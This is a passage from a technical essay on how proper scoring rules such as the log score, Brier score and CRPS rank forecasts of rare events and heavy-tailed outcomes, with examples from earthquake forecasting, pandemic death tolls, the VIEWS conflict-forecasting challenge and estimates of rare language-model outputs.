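Propriety concerns averages, and a real record of rare events can be far from its average. Take the forecasters who say 0.1% and 1% at every plant, and suppose 1% is right. Let d₁ be the difference between their losses at a plant that has an accident, and d₀ the difference at a plant that doesn't. The mean difference is pd₁ + (1 − p)d₀ and the variance is p(1 − p)(d₁ − d₀)². For the mean to be two standard errors above zero, the number of plants must be

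n = 4 × variance / mean²

| | d₁ | d₀ | Plants needed | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.303 | −0.00905 | about 1,070 | 11 |
| Brier score | 0.0179 | −0.000099 | about 1,960 | 20 |

When each forecaster gives the same probability for every plant, only the number of accidents affects the comparison, so the choice of score only determines how many accidents it takes to change the ranking. The Brier score puts the 1% forecaster ahead if more than 5.5 plants in 1,000 have accidents, which is halfway between the two forecasts. The log score does so above 3.9 in 1,000. If the true rate is 10 in 1,000, the log score has the advantage because it is easier to show that the rate is above 3.9 than above 5.5. If the 0.1% forecaster were right, the Brier score would have the advantage.

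Two standard errors is a demanding test if one of the two forecasters is known to be right. The difference in total log score then gives the odds between them. Starting from even, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the right forecaster, on average, after about 213 plants. But there is a 12% chance that none of those plants has an accident, and the odds would then favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. For a single global risk with a 1% chance per year, even 213 questions would take two centuries of annual forecasts.

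Small samples make the score unreliable as well as the ranking. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) stresses that the Brier score is a random quantity. Over 100 plants, a forecaster who correctly gives each a 1% chance of an accident averages 0.0001 if there is no accident, 0.0099 if there is one and 0.0197 if there are two. The chance of no accident is 37%.

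### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists face this problem in experiments run by the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, where rival models forecast earthquakes in thousands of small cells, most of which have none. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) studied how well different scores identify the right model.

The simplest test compares two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 cells, one giving every cell a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 3,000. A forecast wins only if a confidence interval for the difference in expected scores excludes zero. When 1 in 1,000 is correct, the log score picks it 30% of the time and the Brier score 21% of the time. The wrong forecast wins only 0.05% of the time, and the remaining cases have no winner. The log score picks the correct forecast when at least twelve cells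 have earthquakes, while the Brier score needs at least thirteen, which accounts for the whole gap between them. When 1 in 3,000 is correct, both scores pick it about 15% of the time.

Serafini and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, treating a published five-year forecast for 8,993 cells in Italy as the truth. The Brier score ranked a forecast that divided the true probabilities by 1,000 above one that multiplied them by four, and the log score ranked them in the opposite order. They also found that the usual normal approximation gives unreliable confidence intervals for Brier differences in this setting, so the figure of 1,960 plants above is only a rough guide.

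Their main target is a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which earlier earthquake experiments had used. Each forecaster stakes its probability on an earthquake and the remainder on no earthquake, and the forecasters share the pot in proportion to their winning stakes. If the average forecast is a, then a forecaster who said f has a loss of 1 − f/a when the earthquake happens and 1 − (1 − f)/(1 − a) when it doesn't. With true probability p, the expected loss is

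(f − a)(a − p) / (a(1 − a))

Suppose there are so many forecasters that one forecast hardly moves the average, and the average is too high. Then a − p is positive, and a forecaster's expected loss keeps falling as f drops past the true probability to zero. The score is therefore improper, because a forecaster does best by reporting a probability of zero when the average forecast overstates the risk.

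The one exception is a contest between exactly two forecasters, where the gambling score is proper and ranks them as the Brier score does. But some experiments scored each model against a common reference model and then compared the results, which brings the bias back. In the test with 10,000 cells, Serafini and colleagues added a reference forecast of 5 in 1,000. The correct probability was 1 in 1,000, but the gambling score favored 1 in 3,000 a third of the time and almost never favored the correct forecast.

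### Rare questions among ordinary ones

Sets of forecasting questions usually mix rare events with ordinary ones, which creates a more serious problem for the Brier score. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.000081, the same as saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. The log score penalizes the 0.1% forecast as much as saying 58% when the true probability is 50%.

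Suppose half the questions are about chemical plants and the other half are ordinary questions with a true probability of 50%. On each ordinary question, one forecaster says 45% and the other says 55%, so they are equally wrong. They differ in quality only on the plants, where one says 0.1% and the other says 1%. Luck on the ordinary questions now adds noise to the comparison. The better forecaster needs about 3,800 questions to lead by two standard errors under the log score, and about 12 million under the Brier score.

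This is a strong reason to score rare questions separately, which brings the Brier score's requirement back to 1,960. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to performance measures for image analysis, describes another remedy, dividing the Brier score by that of a naive system. According to the guide, the plain Brier score tends to favour naive systems when one class is rare, and the log score heavily penalises missing rare events. Division only partly helps, because the same relative error still counts for less as the event gets rarer. If the naive system always forecasts the base rate p, its expected score is about p, so the excess loss after division is about p(m − 1)². Dividing the log score's excess loss by p leaves m − 1 − ln m, which doesn't depend on rarity.

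### One family of scores

The log and Brier scores belong to a single family, which the cost-loss users make easy to understand. As before, a user's threshold t is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. A wrong forecast harms only the users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability p. Each of them loses |t − p| on average by acting wrongly. If ω(t) describes how many users have threshold t, the expected excess loss is

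∫ |t − p| ω(t) dt, taken between the forecast and the truth

Every smooth proper score for yes/no questions has this form for some ω. The weight ω is constant for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score, which is close to 1/t when t is small. This puts as many users between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, so the log score gives far more influence than the Brier score to people who should act on small probabilities.

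It also explains why the tenfold overestimate still gets a larger penalty than the tenfold underestimate. A forecast of 10% leads some users to pay up to 10% of the loss for protection against a 1% risk, which is up to 9 percentage points too much. A forecast of 0.1% leads others to go without protection that was worth buying, but none of them loses more than 0.9 points. For the two penalties to be equal, the weight has to rise faster than 1/t as t approaches zero.

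A natural choice is to weight thresholds t near zero by t^(−α). A larger α gives more influence to users with low thresholds.

| α | Score | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.81p² | 81p² |
| 1 | Log | 1.40p | 6.70p |
| 1.5 | (no common name) | 2.96√p | 2.96√p |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 |

At 1.5, the rule penalizes underestimating by any factor as much as overestimating by that factor. The Itakura-Saito loss reverses the log score's treatment of overestimates and underestimates. Its penalty for an error of a given factor doesn't depend on p, so a tenfold error counts equally whether the event has a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

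### Rare outputs of language models

That property is useful for testing methods that estimate how often a language model will produce a very rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on small models. Each method estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) first on random inputs. Wu and Hilton drew more than four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

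Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. With squared error, the average would have depended mostly on the methods' performance on the most probable tokens and hardly at all on the rarest. They also report the squared error of the logarithms, which isn't proper but gave the same overall picture.

The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the fit uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, has the weight (t + ε)^−α, where ε is a tiny constant. Much like the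 probability floors that developers use in training, it gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. Parulekar and Liu also weight the tokens so that a given relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity, with an optional extra weight for the rarest.

Parulekar and Liu compared their own method, GA-AMLS, with Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), one of the methods Wu and Hilton introduced. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low, while QLD's are usually too high. The table gives average losses over eight kinds of input. The two halves of the table use different values of ε, so losses can be compared only within a row.

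| α | Model | GA-AMLS | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 |
| 1.5 | 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| 1.5 | 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 1 layer | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 2 layers | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 2 | 4 layers | 4,547 | 857 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss on 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input type when α is 1.5, but QLD has the lower loss on all 24 when α is 2. Changing α changes the relative weight of the two errors and leaves the estimates the same.

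The averages at α = 2 depend heavily on a few severe underestimates. One input type accounts for over nine tenths of GA-AMLS's loss on the two-layer model. An estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000, though both losses depend on the choice of ε. Zeros also affect the comparison with the two methods that search for inputs producing the token. Both methods did better than QLD in Wu and Hilton's experiments, where the fitted formula had removed the zeros, but far worse in Parulekar and Liu's. A bug fix that improved QLD accounts for part of the change.

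Both studies used models with at most four layers, and the reference probabilities for the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in four billion samples, so its estimate has an error of nearly 50%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable tokens, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. The reversal at α = 2 is still easy to believe, because a method that usually overestimates should do well when overestimates are penalized lightly.

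Such a loss is harder to apply to forecasts of real events than in these experiments, because only the outcomes are known. For a forecast f, the Itakura-Saito loss then becomes ln f if the event doesn't happen and 1/f + ln f if it does. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% has a loss of −4.6 and a forecast of one in a billion has a loss of −20.7, so the second forecaster's lead grows by about 16 points. Under the log score, it grows by only 0.01. The second forecaster would lose about a billion points in a disaster, but would stay ahead until then.

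Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, about 2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The last range is too high for most purposes. At α = 3, the loss has the opposite defect to the Brier score's. It penalizes an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-billion event no more than an estimate of half the true probability. Even at α = 2, it penalizes the 100% estimate only as much as a 24-fold underestimate.

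## Heavy tails and the choice of units

Forecasting a death toll, unlike forecasting the answer to a yes/no question, requires a choice of units. An AI system can forecast the number of deaths in the next pandemic, or the base-10 logarithm of that number, which rises by 1 each time the toll grows tenfold. The two forecasts contain the same information, because anyone can convert one into the other. Switching between these scales changes the gap between two forecasters' CRPS values but not the gap between their log scores.

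Let g be the conversion, for example g(y) = log₁₀ y. Converting a density from y to g(y) divides it by the slope g′(y), so the log score becomes

−ln q(y) + ln g′(y)

The extra term depends only on the outcome, so it cancels out of any comparison between forecasters. (Forecasts of whole-number counts give probabilities instead of densities, and then even the individual log scores stay the same.)

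The CRPS becomes

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² g′(x) dx

The cumulative probabilities haven't changed, but each threshold x now has the weight g′(x). For a logarithm, this weight is proportional to 1/x, so the range from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths counts as much as the range from 1 million to 10 million.

Switching from deaths to thousands of deaths divides every CRPS by 1,000 and leaves rankings unchanged, but taking logarithms can change them. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a pandemic will kill 100,000 people, another is certain that it will kill 2.5 million, and it kills 1 million. In deaths, their scores are their absolute errors, 900,000 and 1.5 million, so the first forecaster wins. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, their scores are 1 and 0.40, so the second wins. Scoring raw counts is lenient towards low forecasts of a disaster, because a forecast that understates a toll of 1 million can't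 have a CRPS above 1 million deaths, while the CRPS of an overestimate has no upper limit.

### A pandemic tail on two scales

Suppose the true chance that a pandemic kills more than x people, for any x above 1 million, is

0.01 × (x / 1 million)^(−1.5)

This is a heavy tail with an exponent of 1.5. The chance of more than 1 million deaths is 1%, and the chance of more than 10 million is about 0.03%. A forecaster gives one tenth of the true chance at every such x, so its error is 0.009 × (x / 1 million)^(−1.5). The expected excess CRPS is the integral of the squared error, and the part from thresholds above 1 million is

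0.000081 × 1 million / 2 ≈ 40 deaths

On the base-10 logarithmic scale, the weight of 1/(x ln 10) changes the result to

0.000081 / (3 ln 10) ≈ 0.000012

The expected excess log score is 0.0141 on both scales, as long as the forecast has the right shape below 1 million. This is the same figure as for the chemical plants, because the forecast again assigns a probability of 0.1% where the true probability is 1%.

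These numbers are meaningful only when compared with the penalties for other errors. Suppose the same forecaster also answers a question about annual flu deaths in one country. The true distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, and the forecast is the same curve centred 380 deaths too high.

| Expected excess loss | Pandemic tail ten times too low | Flu forecast 380 deaths too high |
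|---|---|---|
| CRPS, in deaths | 40 | 40 |
| CRPS, in log₁₀ deaths | 0.000012 | 0.0017 |
| Log score, on either scale | 0.0141 | 0.072 |

When outcomes are measured in deaths, the distance-sensitive score penalizes dismissing nine tenths of the pandemic risk as much as a small error about flu. When they are measured in the logarithm of deaths, the penalty for the flu error is about 150 times the penalty for the pandemic error. Under the log score, it is five times as large on either scale.

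Even on the raw scale, 40 deaths is a very small penalty. A forecaster that gave no chance to more than 1 million deaths would have a penalty of only 50. Thresholds above 1 million contribute about 20,000 deaths to the expected CRPS of even a perfect forecaster, because the outcome is uncertain. If a pandemic kills 30 million people, those thresholds add about 29 million deaths to the scores of both the perfect forecaster and the one whose probabilities were ten times too low. The gap between the two is about 29,000 deaths, or 0.1%, while their log scores differ by 2.30.

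Most of the 40 deaths come from the low end of the tail, too, and thresholds above 10 million contribute only 0.4. For a tail exponent of a, the contribution from thresholds beyond x falls as x^(1 − 2a), so raw counts give the far tail much influence only when the tail is very heavy. With the exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, thresholds beyond ten times the cut-off would contribute 58% of the total.

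The choice of units matters most when scores are averaged over many questions. If an event is a hundred times larger, the same relative error produces a CRPS a hundred times as large, so an average over 99 local outbreaks and one large war depends mostly on the forecast for the war. When questions have different units, the average has no clear meaning, because restating a question in cents instead of dollars would multiply its contribution by a hundred.

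Studies of expert judgment have long had to compare forecasts made in different units. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyse 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from 49 studies in many fields, with some quantities in metres and others in micrograms per cubic metre. They argue that comparing the spread of such forecasts requires a measure that doesn't depend on scale, so they introduce a scale-invariant version of the CRPS. A set of questions for AI systems that mixes deaths, dollars and degrees needs a similar measure.

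### When the scores are finite

With heavy tails, the CRPS can be infinite. For a single outcome y, it is

∫ F(x)² dx over x below y, plus ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx over x above y

Death tolls can't be negative, so only the integral above y can be infinite. If the forecast's tail falls like x^(−b), its square falls like x^(−2b), and the integral is finite only if b is greater than 1/2.

A forecast can meet this condition without having a finite mean, which requires b above 1. For such a forecast, the integral is finite, but the other formula for the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, is undefined because both of its terms are infinite. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) therefore states the second formula only for forecasts with a finite mean. Evaluators who estimate the CRPS of an AI system from samples usually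 rely on this formula, and with such a heavy-tailed forecast neither average would converge as the number of samples grew.

The expected CRPS has a stricter requirement. With G as the true cumulative distribution, it equals

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

The second integral is the unavoidable part, and it is finite only if the true distribution has a finite mean. Otherwise every forecast, including the correct one, has an infinite expected CRPS. But the unavoidable part is the same for all forecasters, so the expected difference between two forecasters' scores is still finite if the tail exponents of the true distribution and both forecasts are above 1/2.

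The exponent of 0.62 for epidemics is too low for a finite mean. The world's population limits how large an epidemic can be, so the expected CRPS is still finite, but a single epidemic near that limit would outweigh all the others in the average. Using a logarithmic scale removes this problem, because the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has a finite mean whatever the exponent.

The log score needs a density (or, for counts, a probability), and it is infinite if the forecast assigns zero to the outcome. A list of samples has no density, so evaluators must first smooth the samples or sort them into bins. Otherwise the log score works well with heavy tails. If the forecast has a power-law tail, its log score grows only with the logarithm of the outcome, so the expected score is finite for any true tail exponent.

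The log score of a thin-tailed forecast such as a normal distribution grows with the square of the outcome, so its expected value is infinite if the true tail exponent is 2 or less, even though the forecast density is never zero. The CRPS of the same forecast grows only in proportion to the outcome.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite even for an outcome that the forecast had ruled out. This makes it less sensitive to an occasional bad forecast, which the paper says may seem lenient in some contexts. Forecasting catastrophes is surely one of them, since the occasional bad forecast may be the only one that matters.

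### Scores that don't depend on scale

*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) gives a precise way to describe how much weight a score puts on large events. If a correct forecast with scale σ (for a bell curve, the standard deviation) is shifted or stretched by a small fraction t of σ, its expected loss rises roughly in proportion to t² under all the usual scores. A score is locally scale invariant if the constant of proportionality doesn't depend on σ. This is true of the log score, but the constant is proportional to σ under the CRPS and to σ² under squared error.

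Bolin and Wallin give an example of two quantities with bell-shaped distributions and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The log score penalizes the same relative error equally for both. Under the CRPS, the penalty is ten times as large for the more variable quantity, so a model that forecasts that quantity better will probably get the better overall score, even if it is much worse on the other. Bolin and Wallin also point out that when forecasts cover a map, they are most uncertain far from any measuring station, so the CRPS oddly gives the most weight to the places with the least data.

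The definition covers only small errors because a score whose value never depended on scale would have to ignore how sharp the forecast was. A forecaster would then get no credit for narrowing a range from millions to thousands.

A common remedy is to divide a model's average score by that of a reference forecast. Bolin and Wallin warn that the result is generally improper, even if the original score was proper. Their own solution, the scaled CRPS, divides by the forecast's own spread instead. As a loss, it is

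E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's spread. By itself, it would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, but the logarithm prevents this by penalizing spread. The scaled CRPS is proper and locally scale invariant, and evaluators can compute it from samples without knowing the density. Switching from deaths to thousands of deaths changes every forecaster's score by the same amount.

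The scaled CRPS requires a forecast with a finite mean, so it can't score some forecasts that the ordinary CRPS can. It also can't score a forecast that puts all its probability on a single number, because the spread of that forecast is zero.

The scaled CRPS has a bigger problem with rare events. For a disaster of fixed size that either happens or doesn't, it is half the Itakura-Saito loss plus a constant when the probabilities are small, so it has the same weakness. A forecast of 0.1% scores better than a forecast of 1% by 1.15 each time the disaster doesn't happen, and worse by about 449 when it does.

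Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that full local scale invariance is unnecessarily strict for people who care mainly about extremes. They require it only for the distribution of outcomes in a region of interest, such as values above a high threshold, and call the result local tail-scale invariance. Let W(F, y) be the CRPS integrated only over values above the threshold, and W(F, F) its expected value if the forecast is right. Their scaled version, as a loss, is

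W(F, y) / W(F, F) + ln W(F, F)

The score does not require a probability density, and it weights errors about extremes equally across places where extremes differ in size. The paper tests the score on water levels in the Great Lakes, annual maximum rainfall in the northeastern United States and air pollution in northern Italy. It acknowledges that average scores are unsuitable for someone interested only in the tail exponent.

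The scaled tail score has the same weakness with rare events. In the pandemic example, with a threshold of 1 million deaths, the tenfold underestimate has an expected excess loss of 6.70, but it beats the correct forecast by 2.30 whenever the toll stays below the threshold, which happens 99% of the time. The weakness matters less for annual rainfall maxima if the threshold is low enough that they exceed it in many years.

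Whether a score should be scale-invariant depends on the purpose of averaging the scores. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give a good reason for scale invariance when forecasting rainfall. Places with heavy rain have built their infrastructure for it, so an error of a given relative size does similar harm everywhere. In Bolin and Wallin's counterexample, the outcomes are cases of a disease in counties of different sizes, and a scale-invariant score gives more weight to each person in a small county than to each person in a large one. Death tolls are more like disease cases than rainfall, which is a reason to score forecasts in numbers of deaths when the aim is to measure harm. An evaluator who wants to know how well an AI system judges uncertainty has no such reason to let the largest event decide the result.

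### The VIEWS conflict challenge

A forecasting contest about armed conflict, run by the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), shows how much these choices matter with real data. VIEWS is a project of researchers in Oslo, Uppsala and elsewhere. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 contributions from 13 teams. Teams forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, either for every country in the world or for grid cells about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. They submitted samples from their forecast distributions for each month of 2018 to 2023, and for July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future when they submitted.

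No one died in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-months. A forecast that is always zero has nine of its ten largest errors in the worst months of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine.

The organisers chose the CRPS, in deaths, as the main score. Their previous contest had used the logarithm of deaths plus one, since zero has no logarithm. Hegre and colleagues rightly object that adding one is arbitrary and that, with so many zeros, the choice of constant affects the results. With a constant of 1, going from no deaths to one counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but with a constant of 0.1 it counts more than three times as much.

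Their other reason was that raw counts would probably reward models for forecasting more than zero deaths. This is doubtful for peaceful places. If the true chance of exceeding some threshold is s, a forecast of zero has an expected Brier score of s at that threshold. Forecasting the true chance has an expected score of s(1 − s), which is better by a fraction s. In a grid cell with a 1% chance of any deaths, forecasting the true chances therefore improves the expected CRPS by at most 1% over always forecasting zero. This limit is the same for raw deaths, logarithms and any other scale.

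Scoring raw counts mainly rewards accuracy about wars that are already large. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on another conflict-forecasting model, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine and 10,506 in Sudan between August 2024 and July 2025. With single-number forecasts, a model that overestimated Ukraine's deaths by 20% every month would have a worse total CRPS than one that missed the entire war in Sudan, even though missing a war is the more serious failure for an early-warning system.

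The organisers also used a log score, adapted to samples. They sorted monthly death tolls into eleven bins of increasing width, from exactly zero to more than 1,000, and added one imaginary sample to each bin so that no score could be infinite. With 1,000 real samples, an empty bin gets a probability of 1 in 1,011. The score therefore can't distinguish a forecast that gave a month with more than 1,000 deaths a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one that ruled it out. It also treats 1,001 deaths in a month and 50,000 as the same outcome. Choosing the bins means choosing a scale, which the log score otherwise avoids.

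The two scores rank the organisers' simple benchmark forecasts differently. The scores are country-level averages for 2018 to 2023. The log scores use base 2, which makes them 1.44 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms.

| Benchmark | CRPS, in deaths | Binned log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| Last observed month, repeated | 158.16 | 1.14 |
| The country's past 12 months | 49.36 | 0.65 |
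| Random months from any country, past 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 |

The forecast based on the country's past 12 months does best on both scores. Repeating the last observed month does far worse than always forecasting zero on the CRPS, but clearly better on the log score.

The two scores disagree only because of 2023, when repeating the last month had a CRPS of 679, against 54 for always forecasting zero. Without that year, repeating the last month would have the lower average CRPS, at 54.0 against 57.5.

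Hegre and colleagues attribute this benchmark's poor CRPS from 2021 to 2023 to new wars that it didn't predict. For 2023 that can't be the main explanation, because missing a war adds no more to the CRPS than the number of people killed, and deaths averaged only 54 per country-month. The benchmark must have forecast far too many deaths, probably by repeating Ethiopia's toll from October 2022 throughout 2023. Under the binned log score, the maximum penalty is about 10 points, so one mistake of this kind hardly affects the average.

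The scores also rank forecasts differently at grid level. Always forecasting zero gets a better CRPS than a forecast based on the cell's past 12 months (0.45 versus 0.51), but a worse log score (0.11 versus 0.09).

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues entered the contest at grid level, and in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2026) they examined why the differences between models looked so small. Across the six test years, their main model's average CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with the total number of deaths. Its log score had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of grid-months in which anyone died. So a year's average CRPS mostly reflects how many people died, and its average log score mostly reflects how widespread the violence was. In 2022, their model improved on always forecasting zero by 0.9% under the CRPS and 30% under the log score.

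They also ranked the models within each country and averaged the ranks, which removes the effect of units. Their model then came fifth out of six on the CRPS. Roughly half of the countries had no deaths, and in those countries a model that gives deaths any probability ranks below benchmarks that forecast zero. Among countries and years with some deaths, their model came first on both scores. Averaging ranks gives a peaceful country as much influence as one at war, which is no better for an early-warning system than letting the largest war dominate.

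The imaginary samples also distort the log score when a forecast has few real samples. For the past-12-months benchmark at grid level, Mittermaier and colleagues report log scores of about 0.86, almost ten times the organisers' figure. They appear to have scored the 12 monthly values as 12 samples, while the organisers expanded them to 1,000. With only 12 real samples, the eleven imaginary ones make up nearly half the total and account for most of the benchmark's poor score. Even a correct forecast of zero scores 0.82, instead of the 0.014 it would score with 1,000 samples.

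Results for the future year are incomplete. In February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that the past-12-months benchmark was ahead of every team at both levels. Mittermaier and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that their models finished first among the entries at grid level. The organisers planned a full evaluation article for autumn 2025, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Neither report ranks the teams separately by CRPS and log score, so the only clear reversals so far are among the benchmarks.

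## Which way each rule bends an imperfect model

All the benchmark forecasts in the VIEWS contest were wrong, and the CRPS and the log score ranked different ones worst. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that, over a long enough record, every proper score ranks two forecasters the same way if both have correctly specified models, neither has to estimate anything from limited data, and one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

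In one of Patton's examples, a forecaster fits a straight line to a quantity that depends on the square of a predictor. A line can't follow a curve everywhere, so the choice of loss determines where it fits well. Patton fits the line with three losses, each lowest on average when the forecast is the true mean, and gets slopes of 1, 2 and 4. All three losses would have given the same answer if the forecaster had used the right curve.

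A model that can only produce bell curves has the same trouble with a quantity that usually varies little but occasionally takes extreme values. Suppose 99% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% from one with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on zero.

| | Standard deviation | Chance of an outcome above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.41 | 0.31% |
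| Best normal forecast under the log score | 1.41 | 0.02% |
| Best normal forecast under the CRPS | 1.02 | 0.00004% |

The normal distribution that scores best under the log score has the correct overall variance, half of which comes from the wild 1% of cases. The one that scores best under the CRPS fits the calm 99% and is barely affected by the rest. The CRPS forecast is better for someone who cares about ordinary days, since the log-score forecast is 41% too wide on nearly all of them. Both are bad for someone who cares about outcomes above 5, but the log-score forecast understates their probability by a factor of 16, and the CRPS forecast by a factor of about 7,000.

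Changing the score used to fit a bell curve cannot correct the shape of its tail. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) find in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* that fitting a model to a particular score helps only if the model is close enough to the truth for the score to reward what it was designed to reward.

### Too wide or too narrow

Buchweitz and colleagues take up the question that Wheatcroft left open, of which wrong forecasts each score favours. They compare a forecast whose spread is too large by some factor with one whose spread is too small by the same factor. If the truth is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is normal with the right mean and a standard deviation of s, the expected excess losses are

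log score: ln s + 1/(2s²) − ½

CRPS: √(2/π) × √(1 + s²) − (1 + s)/√π

| Forecast standard deviation | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 |

The log score penalizes the narrow forecast two and a half times as much as the wide one, because the narrow forecast gives far too little density to outcomes away from the centre. The wide forecast gives every outcome at least half its true density, so it never scores more than 0.69 worse than the correct forecast. The narrow forecast scores up to 0.69 better than the correct forecast near the centre, but it gives an outcome of 3 about one 365,000th of its true density and scores 12.8 worse there.

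The CRPS penalizes the wide forecast exactly twice as much as the narrow one. The expected excess CRPS stays the same if forecast and truth are swapped, so forecasting 2 when the truth is 1 gets the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. Measuring everything in units twice as large turns the second case into a forecast of 0.5 when the truth is 1, and halves the penalty because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome.

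This argument holds for any scale family, not just bell curves, as long as the excess loss is finite. A scale family is all the distributions that come from stretching a single shape. A forecast that is ten times too wide therefore has ten times the excess loss of one that is ten times too narrow. For death tolls, which can't go below zero, stretching the distribution multiplies every toll. Under the CRPS, a forecast whose tolls are all ten times too high therefore has ten times the excess loss of one whose tolls are all ten times too low.

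Taking logarithms of the tolls turns this error into a shift up or down, and the CRPS penalizes equal shifts up and down equally. But it still penalizes errors in the spread of the logarithm unequally. The penalty for a spread that is double the correct one is again twice the penalty for a spread that is half the correct one. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting of the thresholds makes the CRPS treat both shifts and errors in spread symmetrically.

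These results depend on measuring errors as ratios. If errors are measured by subtraction, standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the true value of 1, and the CRPS favours the wider forecast (0.028 against 0.046). Machete instead defined equal errors by adding a given error to the true density in one forecast and subtracting it in the other, and found that the CRPS scores the two forecasts equally. Du is therefore right to warn that the common scores don't favour wider or narrower forecasts in general. The theorems also don't show that training on the CRPS produces forecasts that are too narrow. A model that can represent the true distribution would still learn it, and whether weather models trained this way produce forecasts that are too narrow is an empirical question.

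### Heavy tails and an exception

The direction in which the log score bends a model depends on the shape of the distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it favours the wide forecast for normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions, and for the spread of the logarithm in a log-normal distribution. For the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, it penalizes overly wide and overly narrow forecasts equally.

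With a power-law tail, the natural error to study is a wrong tail exponent. Suppose outcomes follow a Pareto distribution, which is a pure power law above some minimum. If the forecast exponent is m times the true one, the expected excess log score is

m − 1 − ln m

This is the same expression that gave the penalty for misjudging a small probability. The penalty is 0.307 for doubling the exponent, which makes the tail too light, and 0.193 for halving it. The CRPS penalizes halving more than doubling. The table uses a true exponent of 1.5 and gives the CRPS in multiples of the minimum outcome.

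| Forecast exponent | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (tail too light) | 0.307 | 0.129 |
| 0.75 (tail too heavy) | 0.193 | 0.900 |

The CRPS penalizes the tail that is too heavy seven times as much as the one that is too light. Applying the CRPS to the logarithm of the outcome reduces the ratio to exactly two, because the logarithm of a Pareto outcome belongs to a scale family. An evaluator choosing between these two forecasts of war deaths with the CRPS would pick the one that nearly rules out the largest wars, while one using the log score would pick the forecast that overstates their probability.

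The log score can favour a forecast that underestimates disasters over one that overestimates them by the same factor. This happens with the inverse gamma distribution, which has a power-law upper tail and a density that drops towards zero faster than any power at the lower end. If its tail exponent is 1, doubling every outcome in the forecast worsens the expected log score by 0.307, while halving every outcome worsens it by 0.193.

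This happens because the distribution's lower end is thin. Doubling every outcome in the forecast makes very small outcomes almost impossible, so the log score penalizes the forecast severely if one happens. Halving every outcome only about halves the density far out in the upper tail, which worsens the score by about 0.69 however large the disaster is. The log score therefore penalizes surprises most heavily at the thinner end of the distribution, which for a heavy-tailed catastrophe may be the harmless end.

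### Covid-19, retail sales and temperature

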